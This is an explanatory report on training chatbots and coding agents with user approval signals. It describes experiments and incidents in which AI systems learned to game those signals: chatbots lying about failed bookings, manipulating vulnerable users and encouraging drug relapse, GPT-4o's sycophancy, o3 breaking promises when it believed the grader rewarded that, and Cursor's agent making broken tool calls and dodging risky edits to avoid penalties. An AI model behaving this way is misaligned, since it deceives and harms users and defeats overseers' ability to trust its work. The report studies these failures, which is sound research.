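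In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming false success but taught it to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. One user wanted a pass to a film festival but was worried about reading subtitles. When the booking tool returned an error, the chatbot trained without a filter invented dates and a price. The chatbot trained with a filter didn't mention the error, agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The user would eventually discover a false claim that the booking had succeeded, but may never find out that the tool failed if they decide not to book.

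The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In booking help and advice on risky acts, the judge often missed the subtler manipulation. Showing it the tool's error and telling it that hiding errors from the user was deceptive did not help much. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by training on the borderline ones that remained. For example, among replies that pass the filter, those that sympathise most with a smoker's reasons for not quitting may get the highest ratings. Training on them then makes the chatbot more sympathetic to those reasons, until it gives replies that the judge would flag.

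In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole because each time a developer detects and removes one kind of manipulation, the incentive produces another that is harder to detect. An audience member suggested identifying gameable users and leaving them out of training. That could help in therapy conversations, if a developer could identify those users, but not in conversations about bookings, where it would exclude everyone.

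The booking problem may have a simpler solution, because the log records whether the tool failed. A developer could withhold the thumbs-up from any reply that follows an error and doesn't mention it. This rule would cover the lie, the change of subject and the discouragement without requiring a judge to decide what counts as manipulation. None of the four filters used such a rule, and it wouldn't work for therapy conversations because they have no equivalent record.

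### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran three existing tests on the trained chatbots. One measures how much a chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. Another measures how much its feedback on a poem, argument or solution changes when the user claims to like it, dislike it or have written it. The third is the share of unfinished sentences for which at least one of 25 completions is toxic. Lower scores are better:

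| Chatbot | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxic completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on a risky act | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

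The chatbot that lied about bookings scored exactly the same as the original. The one that encouraged people to take dangerous risks scored slightly better, and the one trained with safety data scored much better, although it still encouraged users' addictions. Safety data therefore made the harm harder to detect without removing much of it.

The tests didn't detect the change because they don't include the situations in which it appears, such as failed bookings or users who want permission to relapse. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users also behaves normally unless something suggests that the user is gameable, and a quiz question contains no such clue. A better test would use the same kinds of profiles and requests as the training conversations. An LLM judge could then detect the open encouragement in therapy talk, but it would probably miss the subtler manipulation that it missed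 when used as a filter.

Asking the chatbot to explain itself is not a reliable alternative. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, it occasionally described exploiting a user's weaknesses, but more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. It told a man three days off methamphetamine to take some so that he could keep his job, and in its reasoning it called this its duty as a therapist. It hadn't written out any reasoning during training, so the training had distorted its explanations without rewarding them.

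### Are the simulated users realistic?

Williams and colleagues built incentives for harmful behaviour into their simulation. The booking tool always fails, and users who take a dangerous risk always enjoy it. The researchers concede that these features are unrealistic, but say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. They add that repeatedly deploying harmful chatbots to real people would be costly and perhaps unethical.

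The researchers' main reply is that only a small minority of real users need to resemble the simulated ones. Some people like having their views confirmed, some rate an answer before its consequences appear, and some deliberately reward bad behaviour. This reply is persuasive for booking help, where real users couldn't see the error either. It is weaker for therapy talk, because the evidence that 2% is enough comes from the same simulation and depends on very clear clues. Real ratings are also much rarer. The researchers labelled one conversation in eight, while Cider Chat's users rated 2%, though a popular product has far more conversations to draw on.

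Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a finding by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to train on user feedback, though a few widely reported cases can't establish that the training was responsible. The Washington Post later reported that the 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew had included versions of the methods in the therapy experiment.

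Research in 2026 has made the simulated users look less far-fetched. Fortune (2026) reports that a study published in Science that March tested 11 chatbots and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Particle.news' *Science Study Finds Chatbots Over‑Agree With Users, Changing How People Act* reports that the study's roughly 2,400 participants found flattering answers more useful and easier to trust, and were more inclined to use a chatbot again if it flattered them. Flattering answers also left them more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. This suggests that well over 2% of users have an ordinary liking for validation, at least in disputes with other people, though it does not show that they would approve of encouragement to take heroin.

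Anthropic's researchers found some users closer to the gameable profiles in real conversations with Claude. These users treated Claude as an authority and accepted its answers without question, according to the article *How often do AI chatbots lead users down a harmful path?* (2026). In Briefly's extract from the article, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations had at least a mild potential to undermine users' judgment, depending on the type. This happens to be close to 2%, but it counts conversations instead of users, and potential harm instead of approval of harm.

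### Later evidence that training teaches models to please their grader

A chatbot that encourages only gameable users is adjusting its behaviour to whoever is rating it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for a similar tendency in o3, a production model (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They studied versions saved at four stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training.

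A model that tries to please its grader usually behaves like one that tries to help its users, because graders mostly reward helpful work. To separate the two, the researchers gave the model false beliefs about what graders and users wanted. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides in which the grader preferred one way of writing Python code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then wrote code the way its supposed grader preferred, its beliefs about the grader must have mattered more than its beliefs about users. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because the model might have recognised a prompt as a test and done what it thought the evaluator wanted.

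Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When two of those three conflicted with each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

The researchers then tested whether the same tendency affected honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it finish its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse:

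| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the other version when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but much less honest when it believed the opposite. A test on falsifying reports showed a similar pattern.

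Training that rewards cheating seems to make models adjust their style more to what they believe about the grader. The researchers compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's style by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

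When Højmark and colleagues tried the method on a model they had trained to please users, it wrongly indicated a slight preference for the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute the error to that model's training, but it is still a reason to trust changes between versions more than any single version's score. However, the increase during o3's training was small or uncertain on some tasks.

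None of these models was trained on thumbs-up ratings, and nearly all the tests involved coding. Højmark and colleagues caution that a model may attend to its grader in one kind of task and not in another. But if the tendency carries over to chatbots trained on approval, adding an LLM judge to the reward would give the model another grader to attend to. It might then behave well only while it believed the judge was checking.

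## Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Williams and colleagues tested their chatbots only on simulated users, but in April 2025 OpenAI accidentally released a sycophantic model to real users. The model was an update to GPT-4o, the default in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI had added users' thumbs ratings to the rewards used to train it. The company withdrew the update within days and published two explanations. It described in some detail how the model had passed its tests, but not how much the thumbs ratings had contributed to the sycophancy.

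### The release and the rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

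Users had found that the new model praised almost anything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert quotes the model's reply to a user who felt like both a god and a prophet: "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which it regarded as a safety concern.

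Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, report that the rollback restored a late-March version that chief executive Sam Altman had also called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Case reports can't establish how much the chatbot contributed, and the April update was live for only a few days that spring and summer.

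### What OpenAI says went wrong

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several rewards, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules and liked by users. The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

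Changes that pass separate tests can still fail when combined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and that each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.04. With any one change the candid answer still leads by 0.06, but with all three it trails by 0.02, and training then favours flattery.

OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each reward or an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. It could measure that effect by training the same update without the thumbs reward and comparing how often the two versions flatter users. Since OpenAI tests many changes separately before combining them, it may already have had suitable versions to compare, but its release process did not include a sycophancy test at the time.

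The reporting doesn't settle the question either. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams that examined the update concluded that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations users liked. That conclusion ties the problem to the feedback data more firmly than OpenAI's public account does. But the March version was sycophantic before OpenAI added the new reward, so something else must have contributed.

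It is also unclear how new the data were. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, but the second statement calls the thumbs reward an addition. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, such as choosing training examples.

### Why the release tests did not stop it

Approval signals also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the model. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and OpenAI A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores on a small number of users. The test compared thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred one candidate's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

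The higher ratings were weak evidence of quality, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up should earn more of them in a test whether or not its answers have improved. Return visits are a separate measurement, but flattery could increase those too.

Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The newspaper's account suggests a clearer warning, because three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who tried it had liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, but OpenAI did not use one, so the experts had only their impressions to set against the A/B results.

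People in the A/B test liked the model, but the public mocked it within hours. One possible reason for the difference is that the people who complained were OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Another possible reason is that flattery is hard to recognise in a single conversation. Someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant may believe it until they learn that other users were told the same about theirs.

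### Whether people prefer answers that serve them worse

The best experimental evidence on this comes from the Science study of flattering chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

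| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they felt | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Affirming replies got quality ratings roughly 9 to 15% higher. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Many participants also failed to notice the bias. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants called the two kinds of chatbot objective equally often.

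Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply was warm and informal or neutral. Tone made no significant difference to how participants rated the reply's quality or to whether they would return, so they seem to have been rewarding agreement rather than friendliness. Making a sycophantic model sound less gushing might therefore leave most of the incentive for sycophancy in place.

The harm is easier to establish in the imagined disputes because a crowd had already judged them. In the live chats, some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so some of the difference in ratings could come from participants disliking criticism.

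Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. 500 people tried unlabeled neutral, sycophantic and challenging chatbots, then chose which to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. But in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral one did. Affirmation therefore looks less harmful when compared with neutrality than when compared with criticism.

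A model's ordinary behaviour may already be agreeable enough to collect most of the available approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested each version on benchmarks. Then 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions and rated it on a five-point scale:

| Instructions | Correct after repeated challenges | Accepts user's assumptions | Kinder feedback if user likes the work | Satisfaction, compared with "objective" |
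|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 20% | 65% | – |
| None | 60% | 50% | 95% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 59% | 92% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 72% | 90% | +0.52 |

Users were least satisfied with the objective version, which had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the one without special instructions. But the study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small advantage that an A/B test on a popular product would detect.

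These results don't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The accuracy figures come from benchmarks, while the discussion topics had no correct answer. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the chatbot's help, and both versions of the chatbot led to about equally good emails. Some evidence also suggests that ordinary sycophancy can be harmless in some settings. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a chatbot resembling ChatGPT was sycophantic on average but made people's choices less polarised.

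*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gives a more direct example of how a correct answer can lose approval. A participant had a mistaken theory about why a machine-learning model was performing badly, and a chatbot designed to be less sycophantic correctly identified the problem as overfitting. The participant kept believing the theory and gave the chatbot a low reliability rating. In the formula for expected reward, such disagreement raises b, the chance that a good answer gets a low score.

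### What real thumbs ratings reward

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's researchers looked for the same pattern in more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. They used an automatic classifier to identify conversations that might lead users to believe something false, adopt Claude's moral judgments in place of their own, or let Claude make personal decisions for them. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

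The classifier also checked for signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgments, often with regret. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and then said things like "it wasn't me." Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm once a user has noticed it, and people who have adopted a false belief generally haven't noticed.

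This evidence is observational, and the researchers don't know how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Severe cases are also so rare that they would hardly affect an average rating. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common kind of severe case, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has reported

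OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would change how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

Long-term satisfaction may not be much of a safeguard. In the largest study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people were assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found it more helpful, and their sense that it understood them grew. They also became slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51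 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A developer who tracked only satisfaction with the chatbot would have preferred the sycophantic version and missed this difference.

OpenAI reported its first results in the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). It had scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the model that replaced it, and to 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, the share of sycophantic responses fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

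These are large improvements, and the measurements on live traffic address the gap OpenAI had found in its A/B tests. But the company gave no starting rate for live traffic, so the 69% fall could be from 10% of responses to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. It also didn't say whether the same grader produced both the training reward and the test results. If the same grader did both, part of the improvement could come from the model learning what the grader misses, much as the April model had learned what earned a thumbs-up.

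Passing one sycophancy test is also weak evidence that a model will pass others. In Naveed and Fain's feedback test, the strongly sycophantic version looked slightly less sycophantic than the one without special instructions, yet it gave up nearly all of its correct answers under pressure. A release condition based only on the feedback test would have ranked the two in the wrong order. They also found that a small OpenAI model released well after the incident still agreed with users' stated opinions 72–80% of the time, when 50% would be neutral.

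Users' preferences continued to conflict with safety, and some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o when it introduced GPT-5, but didn't withdraw it until February 2026. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

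### Whether to train on thumbs ratings at all

OpenAI doesn't promise in either statement to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. In the second, it defends them as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The GPT-5 card's section on sycophancy doesn't mention them, but OpenAI says elsewhere in the card that it continuously trains the system that routes requests between models on signals that include users' preferences and measured correctness.

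On this view, the mistake was one of balance. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, calls training on human feedback both messy and crucial, and argues that the incident was far more than a problem of training method. A test by Anthropic offers some support for balancing. *Who's in Charge?* used 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over users' judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and selected answers with a reward model trained to favour helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stronger selection changed the share of harmful answers little. The broader reward thus seems to have offset the bias found in raw thumbs ratings, but it did not improve the model's behaviour.

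Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the company's openness but wrote that including thumbs-up data at all is risky, because he doesn't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, objected more strongly, arguing that a model that exploits a mathematics reward produces faulty answers, whereas one that exploits users' approval learns to manipulate users. The therapy and booking experiments support his concern. Some of the manipulation they produced escaped both an LLM judge and standard sycophancy tests, and a counterweight can offset only the kinds of sycophancy its designers can measure.

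Training on only the thumbs-down ratings would avoid directly rewarding flattery, but it would still penalise candour when users resent being corrected. Using the ratings only to compare finished models would keep them out of training, but OpenAI's A/B test also failed at that comparison. Meta's social chat team instead used thumbs-up reactions to help select training examples, but not as a direct reward.

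## User reactions as a reward for Cursor's coding agent

OpenAI took until the following week to replace its sycophantic update, but Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, has cut the cycle of training and release to a few hours. Its coding agent, Composer, is a model that reads files, edits code and runs commands to carry out a request. In March 2026, Cursor described how it trains Composer on users' reactions to the current version and releases a new one as often as every five hours.

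Programmers' reactions may be better evidence than heart reactions, because a programmer usually runs the code and sees whether it works. Even so, Cursor's agent, Composer, twice learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work.

### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor first used live training on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

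0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore earns more reward by showing suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance and withholding the rest. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to more suggestions.

Every suggestion shown gets a label, because the user either accepts it or doesn't. This avoids the problem of users who don't react, which made Meta's heart reactions hard to interpret. Tab also handles over 400 million requests a day, so data are plentiful.

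The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that Tab interrupted programmers with fewer unwanted suggestions, while the number they accepted hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

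### From reactions to a new version of Composer

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar cycle for the agent in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from sessions with the current version and converts users' reactions into rewards. It uses these rewards to update the model's weights, then tests the new version. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases that version and repeats the cycle.

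Composer also trains in simulated environments, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail. Cursor can simulate a programmer's files and tools fairly closely, but Jackson and colleagues consider the programmer much harder to simulate. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment. Live training uses real computers and real users instead.

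Cursor judges its agent's work by two kinds of user behaviour, as Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness*. The first is the Keep Rate, the fraction of the agent's code changes that remain in the user's files after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model reads the user's replies for signs of satisfaction. Moving on to the next feature counts as a good sign, and pasting in a stack trace, the report a program prints when it crashes, counts as a bad one.

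In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team used an LLM judge to label 535,737 exchanges between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. The team instructed the judge not to treat continuing with the work as endorsement of the assistant. Excluding opening requests, the judge labelled 76.6% of the exchanges neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Under a rule like Cursor's, which treats moving on as approval, many of the neutral exchanges would count as positive, so the choice of rule could affect more labels than the judge's mistakes do.

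### Why the data have to be fresh

Cursor updates Tab using a policy gradient, an estimate of how small changes to the model would alter its average reward. For each suggestion in the log, Cursor computes the change that would make the suggestion more probable and multiplies it by the reward, then averages the results to get the update. The estimate is correct only if the suggestions came from the model being updated, so each update makes the existing log slightly out of date.

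Suppose Composer asks clarifying questions in 2% of sessions, only when the request is ambiguous, and users respond well. Training on those sessions makes questions more common. If Cursor kept reusing the same log, questions would keep becoming more common, because the log contains no reactions to unnecessary ones. A log from the new version would include reactions from users who found the questions annoying, and the reward for asking would fall. Jaques and colleagues trained their chatbots on a fixed log, so the chatbots never got this correction.

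Jackson and colleagues say that Composer's live reward is noisy even with fresh data, and that progress requires large batches. Old data would add more error and make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A five-hour cycle lets Cursor train almost entirely on reactions to the current version. For Tab, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update.

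Rapid retraining can correct a mistake only if users react differently once the mistake becomes common. It might have stopped Meta's chatbot from saying goodbye needlessly, since users would presumably give few hearts to a goodbye in the middle of a conversation. It would do less to reduce flattery, because users may keep liking it.

### What the A/B test measured

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, live training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Latency, the time users spend waiting, fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error.

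Cursor had earlier used the same two measures to test semantic search, a tool that finds code by its meaning. AI Engineer (2026) reports that the tool increased code retention by 2.6% in large codebases, and that turning it off led to 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-ups. Live training therefore helped about as much as adding one good search tool, which is a useful gain but small enough for measurement errors to matter.

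Cursor has not published an error rate for the program that detects dissatisfaction. Suppose that 10% of users are dissatisfied, and that the program catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It then flags 12.5% of users, and the reported 3.13% drop brings this to 12.1%. If the error rates stay the same, true dissatisfaction has fallen from 10% to about 9.5%, a relative drop of about 5%. But the same drop in flagged users would appear with no change in satisfaction if the program wrongly flagged 4.6% of satisfied users instead of 5%. A new version of the agent could cause this by leading users to phrase ordinary requests slightly differently.

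The test also measured something close to what the training rewarded. Jackson and colleagues don't list all the rewards, but they say part of the reward came from the model's edits. A Daily Dose of DS tutorial on the method gives kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups as examples of the rewards. If the tutorial is right, the result is weak evidence that the code improved, for the same reason as the thumbs ratings in OpenAI's A/B test. Some of the fall in complaints may also have come from shorter waits.

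### Two faults in the reward

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward.

To see why this happened, suppose that success gets a reward of 1, failure gets −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task one time in five. A real attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken call effectively gets 0 because discarded examples don't affect the update. Training makes real attempts less likely without penalizing broken calls, so broken calls become a larger share of what the model does. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples. If each broken call gets −1, a real attempt is the better choice even with a one-in-five chance of success.

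This is selection bias, and it is worse than at Meta, where users decided whether to leave a reaction. The model's own behaviour determined which examples Cursor discarded, so training could increase the bias.

The second fault was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but it favours making a suggestion once the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how Composer's reward differed. A reward that penalised rejected edits without giving enough credit for kept ones would produce the same behaviour.

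Cursor noticed that editing rates were falling and changed the reward to stabilise them; they would otherwise have dropped steeply. Some of its tests could have failed to reveal the problem. For example, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a test of whether the model refrains from editing when the user has only asked a question, and a model that never edited anything would do well on it.

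Avoiding risky edits can even improve the Keep Rate. Suppose Composer makes 80 routine edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep half. Users keep 82 of the 100. If Composer asks questions instead of making six of the risky edits, users keep 79 of the remaining 94, or 84%. This relative increase of 2.5% is slightly larger than the rise in the A/B test, but users end up with less working code. The post doesn't report how often Composer made edits in the A/B test, so it's unclear whether this contributed to the result.

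Better detection of dissatisfaction would not have fixed either fault. In the first case, a user whose task failed after a broken tool call was probably annoyed, but Cursor discarded such examples, so even a perfect sentiment score would have been lost with them. In the second case, users may have been content to answer questions, and the error was that the reward did not penalize the agent for asking questions instead of making edits.

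### Whether users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, but real users need their work done and are less forgiving, so each attempt at cheating becomes, in effect, a bug report. Their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want.

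Cursor's examples don't support this very well. In the first, the company was discarding the examples that would have revealed the cheating, and the post doesn't say how anyone discovered it. In the second, Cursor noticed the change by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Both discoveries may have depended more on engineers checking the model's behaviour than on users objecting to it.

Engineers can check behaviour in simulations too. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a talk by Lee Robinson of Cursor, describes agents that searched a project's saved history for the solution to a test problem, or looked online for copies of public tests with the answers. Removing the history and restricting internet access noticeably changed the scores. The Qwen team used better-quality tasks and monitored each step the agent took. On three sets of software problems, the share solved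 by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

The argument is strongest for faults that users notice quickly. In the Qwen team's data, 56.6% of complaints were about code that didn't work and 21.1% were about misunderstood requests. The rest concerned omissions, unrequested changes, slowness and poor communication. A programmer can usually see all of these during the session, and Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

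User reactions can miss hidden faults. For example, Composer might build a login page that works but stores passwords unencrypted. The user tries the page, keeps the code and asks for the next feature, so both of Cursor's signals are positive. Tests before release can catch some of these faults, but only the kinds somebody thought to test for.

Measuring the Keep Rate later would expose more of them. After 30 days, however, Composer could have gone through more than 140 versions, and the reactions would apply to a model that Cursor had long since replaced. A fast cycle makes a noisy reward easier to use, but it favours signals that arrive quickly. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

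### Learning from the code users keep

Other developers have used programmers' reactions without such a fast cycle. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Tencent's code-completion model on the code programmers eventually wrote. Their system records the text before and after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. Once the programmer moves on, the system takes the code now between those two passages, and another language model trims it to the length of a single suggestion. Unlike a rejection, which shows only that a suggestion was wrong, the final code also shows what to write instead.

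Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. A model can raise this rate just by suggesting less, as Tab did, but the share of users' code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Because these figures compare different points in time, other changes to the product may have contributed. Dong and colleagues also found that training on too many examples where the right response was no suggestion made the model too reluctant to make suggestions, much as Composer was with risky edits. They settled on one such example for every ten with code, and recommend a smaller share as the dataset grows.

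Whether a developer keeps a piece of code is still only a proxy for whether the code is good. Dong and colleagues filter out errors and hard-coded passwords, but acknowledge that the code a developer keeps may be a quick workaround.

The Qwen team instead tested what to do with responses that users had criticised. It trained a model on the logged sessions and varied how much weight those responses received. It also tried Span-KTO, which applies KTO to each stretch of the agent's work between two user messages and makes the criticised stretches less probable:

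| Treatment of criticised responses | Average score on three software tests |
|---|---|
| Left out | 37.2% |
| Half the normal weight | 35.1% |
| 0.8 of the normal weight | 44.4% |
| Normal weight | 41.8% |
| Made less probable (Span-KTO) | 47.8% |

Leaving out the criticised responses hurt performance, probably because an agent may take dozens of sensible steps before the one that draws a complaint. The dip at half weight has no obvious explanation and suggests that these scores vary considerably between runs. Span-KTO scored highest and nearly doubled the score on an internal test, from 14.8% to 28.1%. However, expert engineers gave the feedback, and the judge rated 98.9% of their evaluations as reasonable. Less experienced users might provide a much weaker signal.

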